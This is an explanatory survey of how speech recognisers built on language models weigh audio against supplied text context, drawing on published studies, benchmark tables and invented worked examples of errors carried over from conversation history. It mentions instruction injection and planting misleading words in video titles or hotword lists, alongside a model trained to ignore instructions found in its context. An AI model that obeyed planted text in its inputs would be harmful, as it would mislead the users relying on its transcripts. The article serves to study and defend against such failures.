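# Robustness of language-model-based speech recognition to misleading text context

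## How a speech recogniser uses text context

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into written text. A basic recogniser takes only audio as input. Many recent systems end in a large language model, which can take in written text as well as encoded audio, so they also accept text such as the transcript of the conversation so far, the title of a video, or a list of names that may come up. Text context is any text that the recogniser receives in addition to the audio. A speech LLM is any language model that receives encoded audio together with text, and in speech recognition it outputs a transcript.

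A recogniser often cannot determine spelling from sound alone, so text context helps. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a person's name, Zhang Guisheng, where two Chinese characters with the sound "gui" could be confused. The recogniser chose the wrong character from the audio segment alone, but chose the right one when it also had the earlier transcript, which already contained the name. If that transcript had contained the wrong character, the recogniser could not have detected the error from the sound. Irrelevant, mistaken or planted text can lead a recogniser to write words that nobody said. Robustness to misleading context is a recogniser's ability to keep transcribing the actual speech when such text is present.

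### From sound to transcript

The first part of a speech LLM is the audio encoder, a neural network that turns the waveform into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each summarising a short stretch of sound. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Shi, Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that joins an encoder of 300 million parameters to a language model of 1.7 billion. The encoder produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech become 125 vectors. *End-to-End Speech Recognition Contextualization with Large Language Models* (Lakomkin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's Speech LLaMA, an early speech LLM that compresses the sound further, to one vector per 320 milliseconds, or about 31 for the same ten seconds.

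A language model represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of fixed length, and the space of these vectors is its embedding space. A projector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors in this space. The projector in *Speak in Context* (Zhang, Mouratidis and Shekhar, 2026) joins several neighbouring audio vectors end to end and passes the result through two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. The output is a shorter series of vectors, each as long as the vector of a text token.

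The language model then receives a single sequence containing the vectors of the instruction, the text context and the audio. It writes the transcript token by token. At each step it uses self-attention, an operation that weighs the earlier positions in the sequence, including the context, the audio and the transcript so far, to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest form of decoding, it emits the most probable token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step. Nothing in this process except the wording of the instruction marks the audio as evidence and the text context as only a hint, so the model has to learn the difference in training.

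Training a whole language model is expensive, so many teams freeze its weights and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. For a frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers (about 16.8 million), a LoRA adapter of rank 32 learns two smaller matrices, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, which together have about 262,000 numbers. The model adds the product of these two matrices to the frozen one. Speech LLaMA has 30 million LoRA parameters and 6.7 billion frozen ones. Zhang and colleagues freeze both the encoder and the language model and train only the connection between them. In the fine-tuning stage of Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, Alibaba's developers update the encoder and the projector (which they call an audio adapter) and train the language model with LoRA.

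How a recogniser uses context also depends on how its training error is computed. Lakomkin and colleagues computed Speech LLaMA's error only on the spoken words, not on the context tokens. The model therefore learned to use a video's title to the extent that it helped predict the transcript, and nobody had to label which titles were relevant.

### The task as a conditional probability

Let X be the audio, C the text context and Y the transcript, a sequence of tokens y₁ to y_T. The recogniser models the probability of the transcript given both inputs:

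p(Y | X, C) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X, C), with t running from 1 to T.

Without text context, the expression reduces to p(Y | X). The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* gives the same formula, but with the task instruction as a separate term. C appears in every factor of the product, so context can affect any word of the transcript, including words unrelated to the names or topics it was meant to supply. The earlier output also appears in every factor, so a word that enters the transcript from the context helps determine the words after it.

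History is text context made of earlier turns or utterances. For turn k of a conversation, a history of length N is the list of the last N transcripts:

Cₖ = (Yₖ₋N, …, Yₖ₋₁).

The list of previous turns is shorter or empty at the start of a conversation. Zhang and colleagues put the list in the prompt as an ordinary sentence that gives the number of previous turns and then their text. For a first turn, they write that there is no conversation history.

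The formula does not specify where the earlier transcripts come from. Oracle history consists of correct human transcripts, which developers have for their training data but a deployed system lacks. Predicted history consists of the recogniser's own earlier output, including its errors. The system in *Speak in Context* is trained with correct transcripts as history, but in use its history comes from rough drafts by a separate, simpler recogniser. A model trained this way receives history with errors only once it is in use, and this mismatch is known as contextual exposure bias.

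### Earlier ways of adding context

Recognisers accepted hints long before speech LLMs. In the older arrangement an acoustic model proposed candidate transcripts and a separate language model, or a graph built from a list of expected phrases, added its own score during decoding. In simplified form the system looked for the transcript that maximised

log p(Y | X) + λ log p_LM(Y),

where p_LM is the probability of the text according to the separate model and λ is a number that the developer sets. Lakomkin and colleagues count three limits of the earlier methods. The bias works on single words and phrases and cannot draw on a text as a whole, for instance on its topic. Keeping the bias from becoming too strong usually takes a hand-set number such as λ, or else a special architecture and training procedure. And some of the methods influence only the decoder, the part that writes the text, without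 acting directly on the audio encoder. Speech LLaMA has no setting for the strength of the bias, because the model learns from its training examples how far to rely on the context. That is convenient, but it also removes a control. With λ at zero the older system ignores the hints altogether, and at any other value the developer knows how much weight they carry. A speech LLM offers no equivalent number to read or turn down.

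Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, falls between the two designs. OpenAI trained its decoder on speech rather than adapting a general language model, but for long recordings the decoder can take the transcript of the preceding segment as a prompt.

### Who writes the context

The sources of text context differ in who writes them, and so in how they go wrong.

| Source | Who writes it | How it can mislead |
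|---|---|---|
| Earlier utterances | The recogniser itself, once in use | Repeats earlier recognition errors; may concern a topic the speakers have left |
| Assistant replies | A dialogue system | May repeat a misrecognised word as if it were settled; may name things the user never mentions |
| Titles and descriptions | Whoever publishes the recording | May not match the speech; a stranger can plant words in them |
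| Biasing list | A user, a developer or a search program | Most entries may go unspoken; some may sound like the word actually spoken |
| Draft transcript | A simpler recogniser on a first pass | Contains that recogniser's errors |

Some text context, such as a video's title and description, is not written to help the recogniser. Lakomkin and colleagues trained on public Facebook and Instagram videos, about a quarter of which had such text, and they note that it does not always match what is said in the video. They also capped the text at 50 tokens, so the system received only part of a long description, and a useful name could be in the part that was cut.

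A biasing list gives a speech recogniser words or names that may be spoken; product documents often call its entries hotwords. For training, Zhang and colleagues take short phrases at random from the correct transcript of the utterance, then add distractors, rare words that do not occur in it, so that the model learns not to copy everything on the list. The prompt introduces the whole list as words that the speech "might contain". In use, there is no correct transcript, so the phrases come from the first recogniser's rough draft. A wrong word in that draft can therefore be given to the second recogniser as a word to expect.

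In a voice assistant, one recognition error can affect more than one category of text context. If a user asks about one medicine and the recogniser writes another, the assistant's reply will probably discuss the wrong one. The next turn then begins with an incorrect transcript and a reply that agrees with it because of the same error.

### Word error rate and entity recall

The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate (WER). A program aligns the transcript with a human reference and counts the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I. With N words in the reference,

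WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100% because there is no upper limit on insertions. If a speaker says "yes please" and the recogniser writes those two words followed by five from the previous turn, the WER is five insertions divided by two spoken words, or 250%. For Mandarin and some other languages, evaluators count characters instead and report a character error rate.

WER treats all words alike. Entity recall is the share of target names or terms that appear correctly in the transcript. The two can give opposite verdicts, as an invented sentence of twenty words shows:

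*The patient in room four should take ten milligrams of hydroxyzine at night and stop if she feels dizzy again.*

Suppose the recogniser transcribes a twenty-word sentence correctly except that it writes "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure, instead of "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine. Its word error rate (WER) is only 5%, but its entity recall is 0% because it missed the sentence's one target term. A second recogniser gets the drug name right but writes "a patient" for "the patient" and "is dizzy" for "feels dizzy", and drops "again". Its WER is higher, at 15%, but its entity recall is 100%, and a nurse could safely use its transcript but not the first one.

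Entity recall is flawed too, because it falls when a transcript omits a term but not when it adds a false one. A transcript that contained both drug names, one after the other, would have an entity recall of 100% and a WER of 5%. This matters a good deal for misleading context, where the typical error is a transcribed word that was never spoken.

### What current products accept and claim

Text context is now an ordinary product feature. Qwen3-ASR, which Alibaba released with open weights in January 2026, takes it in the system prompt, the part of the input that a developer normally writes before the user's material arrives. The text can have any format, according to *Qwen3 ASR 1.7B*, a deployment guide for vLLM, which is software that runs such models. Slator's *Alibaba’s New Speech Recognition Model Pushes Accuracy But Keeps Weights Closed* reports that Qwen3-ASR-Flash, a closed model that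 customers use over the internet, accepts context such as keyword lists, full paragraphs and entire documents.

Qwen3-ASR's developers trained it to treat the text context as background knowledge and ignore any instructions in it. This is meant to prevent instruction injection, in which somebody hides a command in the input. But a model that ignores every command may still copy a wrong name from a background document, because the name is not a command.

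The Qwen-Audio-ASR models, a separate Alibaba line, rely on instructions instead. All five variants of version 3.1, including the one for live transcription, accept both history and hotwords. Version 3.1 keeps the previous version's scheme, which *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The prompt states that the history may be incomplete, irrelevant or incorrect, and that the audio is the main evidence. The training examples include correct, conflicting, noisy and empty histories. Hotwords come in two tiers. A small set of high-confidence terms strongly influences the output, and a broader pool influences it less.

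Published figures show how much a good hotword list can help. Version 3.0 has a WER of 1.19% on LibriSpeech recordings of English audiobooks, but its recall without a list is only 62% on a separate, harder internal test of person names. The table gives recall in per cent, first without and then with the list, for version 3.0, ByteDance's Doubao-ASR, and Fun-ASR-Flash, which is from Alibaba's preceding line.

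| Terms on the list | Doubao-ASR | Fun-ASR-Flash | Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person names, high priority | 32.27 → 82.64 | 37.33 → 95.26 | 62.12 → 99.43 |
| AI entities, high priority | 44.21 → 65.24 | 79.88 → 90.55 | 88.22 → 99.39 |
| Trending buzzwords, high priority | 48.24 → 91.95 | 43.26 → 82.53 | 63.08 → 99.46 |
| Trending buzzwords, broader pool | 51.24 → 89.48 | 53.92 → 87.00 | 74.00 → 88.34 |

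Every system in the comparison shows these large gains, but they are gains in recall only. The results omit the number of listed terms that a recogniser wrote but nobody said, and a system that pasted the whole list into every transcript would score 100%. The developers were aware of this danger, because the reward they used in the last stage of training penalises false insertions, but they did not publish the rate of false insertions. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* gives recall figures for the newer model that are identical to the second decimal place, which suggests that the team reused the earlier figures rather than measuring again.

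The evidence for history is weaker. Both Qwen-Audio reports give the same eight examples, and history helped in all of them. Without the earlier text, for instance, "unigram" was transcribed as "unique" and the abbreviation "TCC" as "GGC". Neither report's section on history compares error rates with and without it, and the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* contains no test with irrelevant history, although its prompt warns that the history may be irrelevant. The robustness suite in the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* covers only difficulties in the speech and the recording: accents, dialects, heavy noise, tongue-twisters, and the voices of children and elderly people. That report's evaluation gives no results for text context, helpful or misleading.

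## Why text context can override the sound

A speech LLM has two kinds of evidence about each word, the sound and the text context, and they sometimes favour different words. An ideal recogniser would combine them using probability theory, but even it would sometimes write a word that nobody said. A trained network can also make other kinds of error.

### Weighing sound against context

Bayes' rule rewrites the probability of a transcript Y, given the audio X and the context C, as

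p(Y | X, C) = p(X | Y, C) p(Y | C) / p(X | C).

The denominator is the same for every candidate transcript, so it has no effect on which one wins. Suppose also that the audio depends on the context only through the words, so that once the words are fixed, the context gives no further information about the sound. Then

p(Y | X, C) ∝ p(X | Y) p(Y | C).

The first factor is the probability of this sound if the speaker said Y, and the second is the probability of Y given the text alone. In *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers*, Deng, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this old view of speech recognition the noisy source-channel formulation, in which somebody sends a message and the recogniser receives a distorted copy.

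The assumption about the audio is a simplification. *ProfASR-Bench* (Piskala, 2025), a benchmark of professional speech, includes the prompt "This is British female speaking", which helps predict how the words will sound but is little help in predicting which words they will be. The assumption is roughly right for titles, name lists and earlier turns.

Now take two candidates, a and b, that differ in one word. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

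log [p(a | X, C) / p(b | X, C)] = log [p(X | a) / p(X | b)] + log [p(a | C) / p(b | C)].

The log-odds between two candidate words are the sum of an acoustic term and a context term, so a large enough context term outweighs any given acoustic term.

In an invented example, a doctor says "hydralazine", and the recogniser has to choose between that word and the antihistamine "hydroxyzine". (Piskala uses the same pair to illustrate a dangerous recognition error.) The sound favours "hydralazine" by 4 to 1, but the text context, a note about an itching patient, favours "hydroxyzine" by 10 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 4 in favour of "hydroxyzine", so the wrong word has a probability of 10/14, or about 0.71. If the note favoured "hydroxyzine" by only 3 to 1, the right word would be more likely, with a probability of 4/7, or about 0.57.

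Noise lowers the threshold. It makes different words sound more alike, which moves the acoustic odds towards 1 to 1.

| Recording | Sound favours "hydralazine" by | Context favours "hydroxyzine" by | Probability of "hydralazine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very clear | 20 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary | 4 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.57 |
| Noisy | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.40 |
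| Word inaudible | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.25 |

A note that does no harm in a quiet consulting room can therefore change the name of the drug on a bad telephone line.

Writing "hydroxyzine" at a probability of 10 in 14 can be reasonable. If doctors who have such a note in front of them and make such a sound mean "hydroxyzine" ten times in fourteen, a recogniser that chooses it will make the fewest errors overall. The recogniser is at fault when it uses odds of 10 to 1 that the text does not justify.

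### Why irrelevant text should not matter, and why it can

If the text has nothing to do with the speech, then p(Y | C) equals p(Y), the probability of the words without the text. An ideal recogniser would therefore produce the same transcript however long the text was and however many names it contained.

A network learns to judge whether the text context is relevant only if doing so improves its predictions on the training data. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to the correct transcripts of the training examples. If every example comes with relevant, correct text, a name in the context is almost always the right choice when the speaker says something similar. Training then doesn't penalize the network for always relying on the text, and the network sees no examples of irrelevant text from which it could learn the difference.

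Extending the hydroxyzine example shows what a recogniser could learn from the missing cases. Suppose that half of all notes belong to the wrong patient, and that without a relevant note the two drugs are equally likely. A recogniser that cannot tell which notes are wrong should average the probabilities for correct and wrong notes. "Hydroxyzine" then has a probability of ½ × 10/11 + ½ × ½, or about 0.70, and the context odds fall from 10 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. The acoustic odds of 4 to 1 for the right word now outweigh the context odds, giving that word a probability of about 0.63. A recogniser trained only on correct notes would still use context odds of 10 to 1 and choose the wrong word.

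An experiment with a different kind of text gives this account some support. The recogniser in *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) first writes the phonemes, the individual speech sounds, and then the ordinary transcript. Its developers examined the attention maps, which record how heavily the model weighs each earlier position, and found that it attended to the audio while writing the phonemes, but almost only to the phonemes while writing the transcript. They attribute this to teacher forcing, the standard practice of training a model on the correct earlier tokens instead of its own output. The phonemes were always right during training, so the model had no incentive to check them against the audio. The model produces the phonemes itself, but the incentive is the same for a title or an earlier turn supplied from outside. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026)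 describes a similar over-reliance, called history overfitting, when the text consists of correct earlier transcripts.

A speech LLM only approximates the formula. It has no separate acoustic and context terms, and it is not guaranteed to combine the two kinds of evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Its probabilities may also be unreliable. *Large Language Model Guided Decoding for Self-Supervised Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that large language models' next-token probabilities are not calibrated, so tokens given a 70% probability need not be right 70% of the time.

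In older systems with a separate language model, the hand-set weight λ multiplies the context term of the log-odds. At λ = 0.5, context odds of 10 to 1 shrink to about 3.2 to 1, and the system again outputs "hydralazine".

### Copying from the context

The first detailed test of how a speech LLM uses its context dates from September 2023. Lakomkin and colleagues altered the titles and descriptions that accompanied 3,200 test videos (about 34 hours of speech) and measured the WER of their trained Speech LLaMA again. They also counted errors on rare words separately.

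| Text context at test time | WER (%) | WER on rare words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real title and description | 11.22 | 23.88 |
| None | 11.98 | 28.64 |
| Random words from the training data | 12.07 | 28.85 |
| Real text, with matching rare words respelled | 11.89 | 28.31 |
| Real text, with a similar-sounding word added | 11.46 | 25.59 |
| The rare words actually spoken | 10.50 | 19.54 |

In the respelling test, Lakomkin and colleagues took each rare word that occurred in both the text and the speech and replaced its written form with another spelling of the same sound, as if "ball" became "bawl". They left the rest of the title and description in place, so the model could still have used them to work out the topic. Yet the error rate rose by 0.67 points, almost nine tenths of the 0.76-point improvement that real context had given over no context. On rare words, respelling removed 93% of the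 improvement. The researchers infer that most of the benefit came from the model finding a written word that matched the sound and copying its spelling. A bare list of the correct rare words also worked better than any real description, which supports this inference.

The share is probably somewhat too high as a measure of copying. Respelling a word removes the right answer but also supplies a wrong one, so some of the extra errors may come from the model writing "bawl". If so, general knowledge of the topic could have helped more than the figures suggest. The researchers also selected test videos in which the speaker says at least one uncommon word from the text, which favoured copying.

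The model can transcribe a name that is new to it by copying the name from the text context, because copying only requires the spelling to fit the sound. For the same reason, it can copy a wrong name that fits nearly as well, whether the name came from an earlier recognition error or someone planted it. Speech LLaMA was selective about what it copied, however. When the context contained both the right word and a similar one, the model kept about two thirds of the benefit of real context, and random words made results only 0.09 points worse than no text.

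That resistance fits the argument about training, because some of the titles and descriptions in Speech LLaMA's training data did not match the speech, so the model had been trained on some irrelevant text. Random words are also an easy case, since few of them will resemble what the speaker says and together they do not read like a description. Training with context slightly raised the error rate when no text was given at test time, to a WER of 11.98%, against 11.70% for a version never trained with context. With random words as context, the model's WER was 0.37 points higher than that version's.

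A more recent recogniser did much worse with extra words. Deng and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained an ordinary speech LLM on speech and transcripts, then prompted it to pay extra attention to a biasing list. The table gives percentage error rates on the two LibriSpeech test sets, the second of which is harder.

| Biasing list | Easier set: all words | Easier set: words outside the list | Harder set: all words | Harder set: words outside the list |
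|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 1.40 | 5.10 | 3.18 |
| 100 words | 2.42 | 1.60 | 5.56 | 4.03 |
| 500 words | 5.99 | 5.25 | 13.80 | 12.78 |

With 100 words on the list, the model made fewer errors on the target words and more on the others. With 500, it did worse on both. The formula does not easily explain the added errors on words outside the list, since a list of rare words should barely change the odds between two common ones. The larger losses on the harder recordings are consistent with a weaker acoustic term. However, these error rates do not show how many of the new errors were words copied from the list and how many came from a general breakdown under an unfamiliar prompt. Another comparison, *How to Recognize New Words* (2026), also found that speech LLMs gained from relevant listed words and were sensitive to a growing number of irrelevant ones.

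Some recognisers hardly react to text. Piskala gave Whisper-small, a small version of OpenAI's recogniser, several prompts with the same synthetic speech. Its WER was 9.98% with no prompt, 9.95% with a prompt about the wrong subject and 9.92% with the correct transcript as the prompt. Since even the correct transcript barely helped, the model's context term is close to zero, and it resists misleading text only because it makes so little use of any text. The mismatched prompts were also mild. A financial recording came with the statement "This is about cooking recipes", which contains no word that competes with the ones spoken.

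### When text and audio disagree

Much of the recent evidence on text preference comes from audio-language models, which are general systems that transcribe recordings and answer questions about them. Researchers give a model a recording and text that contradicts it, then count how often the model's answer matches the text.

In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 3,000 samples of everyday sounds, emotional speech and vocal noises, and warned the models that the accompanying description might be inaccurate or irrelevant. On questions about sounds, Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy fell from 87.8% without a description to 1.7% with a false one. Irrelevant descriptions had much smaller and less consistent effects: Qwen-Audio-Chat stayed at 87.9%, SALMONN-13B fell from 70.0% to 55.3%, and the smaller SALMONN-7B rose from 62.2% to 73.8%. The researchers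 checked the confidence of two models and found it about as high with false descriptions as with true ones, so flagging low-confidence answers would not catch these errors.

The study closest to speech recognition, *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026), paired natural speech in eight languages with a transcript in which one detail had changed, such as "three cats" to "five cats". The model had to choose between the two versions. The prompt said that the transcript might be wrong and instructed the model to answer from the audio. Across 57,602 items, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the altered text in 16.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 23.2%, Ultravox in 48.8% and Qwen2-Audio in 63.2%.

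Poor speech recognition does not explain those rates. Billa replaced the audio with a Whisper transcript, kept only the cases in which Whisper had the crucial detail right, and gave the models the transcript and the conflicting altered text with the same kind of warning. Gemini then followed the altered text in 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%. The audio was better evidence for Gemini, which had answered 97.2% of questions correctly from the audio alone and 93.9% from Whisper's transcripts alone. Even so, it followed the false text over the audio about ten times as often as over the transcript. Under the odds formula, equally strong evidence should count equally whether it is audio or text.

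Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the shift in log-odds directly in *Beyond Text Following*. They kept the audio fixed, removed only the conflicting text, and compared each model's scores for the two answers. On items from Billa's English set, five open-weight models gave the answer supported by the audio 96.5% of the time without the text and 34.4% with it. In 57.5% of the items, adding the text changed the log-odds from favouring the audio's answer to favouring the text's, even though the models had extracted enough from the sound to answer correctly.

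The order of the inputs can also matter, although the formula doesn't include it. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of conflicts when the text came after the audio, and in about half when the audio came last. Ultravox favoured the text in either order. The researchers then identified the parts of each network that mattered most for processing text and disabled them. On altered adjectives, this raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of following the audio from 33% to 82%, so the model still had usable information from the sound.

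*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for tone and voice. It tested six models with text that contradicted the speaker's emotion, identity or sarcasm, and found that they followed the text 78% of the time on average. A simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender from Qwen2-Audio's internal signals with perfect accuracy, even when the model's answer followed false text.

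Researchers agree less about the remedy. Cho and colleagues copied audio signals from late layers of the network back into early ones, which raised the average rate of following the audio from 35% to 46%. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated this on 300 spoken-word conflicts, it corrected 14 answers but introduced 12 new errors. They used a different synthesiser for the test speech and suspect that the method depends on finely tuned settings.

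None of these percentages can serve as an error rate for transcription. The test questions have two possible answers, while a recogniser chooses among a whole vocabulary, most of which the sound rules out. The false text in these tests also states the wrong answer outright, which a title or an earlier turn in a conversation seldom does. Speech LLaMA's small loss from random words shows that the effect can be mild when nothing in the text competes with the speech. Billa's test is much closer to the case of a recogniser that receives a rough draft of the same utterance, because a wrong word in the draft directly misstates what the speaker said.

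The form of the output may also matter. When Banerjee and colleagues blocked part of the network's access to the false text, Qwen2-Audio's text-following rate on free-form answers fell from 100% to 38%. Their interventions had no such effect on multiple-choice questions. A transcript is free-form, so multiple-choice results may not carry over to transcription, in either direction.

One of Billa's results suggests that transcribing the audio does not by itself protect a model from misleading text. When Gemini had to transcribe the audio before answering, its rate of following the altered text rose from 19% to 33% on the English and Japanese items. Billa attributes the increase to transcription strengthening the model's reliance on text. Another possibility is that Gemini copied the altered detail into its transcription, which would be the error that matters in speech recognition. Telling the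 model that the supplied transcript had been deliberately corrupted reduced the rate to 3.8%. How much weight a model gives to text therefore depends partly on what the prompt says about the text's source, and a developer can change that weight without modifying the audio encoder.

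## Irrelevant history and errors carried over from earlier turns

Suppose a patient phones a clinic's voice assistant and asks about a physiotherapist called Dr Thole (an invented name). If the recogniser writes "Dr Toll", the history is relevant but contains an error, which may recur the next time the patient says "Thole". If the recogniser gets the name right and the patient then asks about the toll on a nearby bridge, the history is accurate but irrelevant to the new question, and the recogniser may write "the Thole on the bridge".

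Better transcription of the earlier turn would stop "Toll" from recurring, but it would not help in the bridge example, where the recogniser has to detect that the caller has changed the subject. A history of several turns can contain both transcription errors and irrelevant text.

### How an error returns

A recogniser trained on oracle history has to work with predicted history in use. Guo, Li and colleagues call this mismatch contextual exposure bias in *From Oracle to Noisy Context*. The name extends "exposure bias", an older term for a similar problem within a single utterance. Cui, Kingsbury and colleagues (2021) describe that problem in *Reducing Exposure Bias in Training Recurrent Neural Network Transducers*. The earlier type of recogniser they study learns from correct earlier tokens but in use has to continue from its own mistakes. In contextual exposure bias, the mistakes come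 from earlier recordings, so a recogniser that recovers well from an error within a sentence may still have trouble with one from the previous turn.

The call to the clinic shows how the feedback works. The odds below are invented, and the acoustic odds are multiplied by the context odds, as in Bayes' rule.

| Turn | Sound favours | History favours | Probability of "Toll" | The same without history |
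|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Toll", 3 to 2 | Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | "Thole", 3 to 2 | "Toll", 4 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 3 | "Thole", 5 to 1 | "Toll", 8 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

In the first turn, a passing lorry masks the start of the name "Thole" and the recogniser writes "Toll". The assistant replies that Dr Toll works on Thursdays, so the history now contains the wrong name twice. In the second turn, the patient says the name clearly enough for the recogniser to get it right from the sound alone, but the history outweighs the sound and it writes "Toll" again. By the third turn, the history contains the wrong name four times, and the recogniser still writes "Toll" even though the patient pronounces the name with great care.

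All four mentions come from one noisy syllable. An ideal recogniser would count them as one weak piece of evidence, because the sound of the first turn favoured "Toll" by only 3 to 2. But in oracle history, repeated names are always correct, so a recogniser trained on it does not learn to discount repetition. A short history does not necessarily end the loop. If the history covers two turns, the first turn has dropped out by the fourth, but the second and third also contain the wrong name.

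Even a fairly accurate recogniser will often have an error somewhere in its history. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) describes an Alexa application that helps people with cooking and home repairs. One author checked the transcripts by hand and found recognition errors in 4.1% of utterances and at least one error in 18.2% of dialogues. If each utterance independently had a 4.1% chance of containing an error, a history of five utterances would contain at least one about 19% of the time.

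An assistant can keep a misheard name from carrying over into later turns by checking it with the user, but current voice agents do this unreliably. In the *τ-Elicitation* (2026) benchmark, agents have to collect exact names and similar details from a simulated caller. They often failed to notice that they might have misheard, and when they did check a detail they had wrong, they corrected it only 24–37% of the time. The simulated caller spelled accurately and corrected mistakes that the agents read back, so agents may well do worse with human callers.

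### Correct, predicted and random history in recorded talks

To measure how much imperfect history degrades recognition, Guo and colleagues built a recogniser from the audio encoder of Whisper large-v3 and Vicuna-7B, an open-weight language model. They trained it on TED-LIUM 3, a collection of recorded TED talks, and kept the encoder frozen throughout. They first trained only the projector, on speech without history. They then added the previous one to five utterances of the same talk to the prompt and trained the projector together with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. They trained a separate model for each number of utterances.

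The table gives the WER on TED-LIUM 3 test talks for the models that were trained on oracle history without context dropout. The last column shows the results when text sampled at random from the TED data replaced the history. Without any history, the WER was 7.89%.

| Earlier utterances (N) | Correct history | Predicted history | Random history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 5.85 | 8.32 |
| 2 | 6.73 | 6.89 | 8.43 |
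| 3 | 7.35 | 7.05 | 7.64 |
| 4 | 8.54 | 7.74 | 9.75 |
| 5 | 8.72 | 10.34 | 11.83 |

Using the model's own transcripts as history instead of correct ones raised the WER by 0.16 points with two earlier utterances and by 1.62 points with five, but lowered it with three (from 7.35% to 7.05%) and by more with four. The results therefore don't show the steady increase one would expect if a longer history contains more errors.

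A recogniser has no obvious way to benefit from mistakes in its history, so the reversals are probably noise. The model could generate up to 200 tokens per utterance, and a few outputs with long repetitions could shift the total noticeably. The researchers give one figure per setting, with no confidence intervals. Since the reversals are 0.30 and 0.80 points, the 0.16-point loss with two utterances is too small to be reliable. The loss with five utterances is better evidence, though it is a single result.

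History length seems to have mattered more than errors in the history. Even with error-free transcripts, the WER rose from 5.60% with one earlier utterance to 8.72% with five, which is worse than with no history. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Speech Recognition by Learning Audio-textual Cross-modal Contextual Representation*, saw a similar pattern in a recogniser that predates speech LLMs. Its history came from encoded speech rather than recognised text, so it could not contain transcription errors. On a test of Mandarin conversations, its character error rate was 15.1% with no earlier sentences, 14.9% with one and 16.2% with three. Wei and colleagues attribute the increase to excess information drawing the model's attention away from the current sentence.

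Random history made the WER higher than predicted history did at every length. How much of that is harm depends on the comparison. With one earlier utterance, random text gave a WER 2.47 points higher than predicted history, but only 0.43 points higher than no history at all. Most of the difference was therefore the loss of useful text. With five utterances, random text gave a WER almost 4 points higher than no history, so the recogniser would have done much better with an empty prompt. (In some of the team's other configurations random history even lowered the WER, because the result with predicted history was so poor.)

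The comparison with no history is uncertain. If the 7.89% figure comes from the first stage of training, that model had a trained projector but no LoRA adapter, while the models with history had extra training. Some of the apparent gain from history would then come from the adapter, and random text would do more harm than it appears to.

Lakomkin and colleagues found that random words hardly affected Speech LLaMA. Sentences from another talk look much more like real context, which may explain part of the difference, although the two models were also trained differently. The harm probably also depends on how unrelated the context is. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), which studied recognisers that take in up to an hour of audio, replaced the surrounding audio with 20-second segments from elsewhere. Segments from the same recording did less harm than segments from other recordings, and other recordings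 in the same dataset did slightly less harm than recordings from a different one. If the same holds for text, random TED sentences are a fairly mild test for a recogniser of TED talks.

Guo and colleagues also tested their models on LibriSpeech audiobooks, which they had not used in training. The errors in predicted history had a more consistent effect there. The table gives the average WER over the easier and harder test sets, which was 7.31% without history.

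| Earlier utterances (N) | Correct history | Predicted history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 7.59 |
| 2 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| 3 | 6.27 | 7.86 |
| 4 | 6.64 | 7.97 |
| 5 | 7.48 | 7.92 |

On these audiobooks, the models did clearly better when given correct transcripts of the previous two to four utterances than when given no history. When the history was their own transcripts, they did worse than without it at every length. A developer who had tested only with correct transcripts would have expected two earlier utterances to improve results by about one point, but would have got a slight loss instead.

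Errors in the history did less harm in an older system. *LSTM-LM with Long-Term History for First-Pass Decoding in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2020) gave earlier utterances to a separate language model, which helped to score candidate transcripts. One correct earlier utterance reduced the WER from 16.20% to 15.67%, and using recognised history instead of correct history made a relative difference of less than 1% in WER. The corresponding difference was 19% for the speech LLM on TED talks with five earlier utterances. The separate language model may explain part of the contrast, but the two studies also used different speech and history lengths.

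In *Enhancing Dialogue Speech Recognition with Robust Contextual Awareness via Noise Representation Learning*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2024) measured the harm from recognition errors in conversations with a booking assistant. Their recogniser had separate encoders for speech and dialogue history, and a decoder first trained on written dialogues. They added everyday noises such as drilling and sirens to the test recordings at two levels. At 0 decibels, the noise is as loud as the speech.

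| WER (%) | No added noise | Mild noise (20 decibels) | Severe noise (0 decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-only version | 8.88 | 10.58 | 17.61 |
| History from the model's own transcripts | 7.39 | 7.51 | 13.33 |
| History from correct transcripts | 7.01 | 7.25 | 12.28 |

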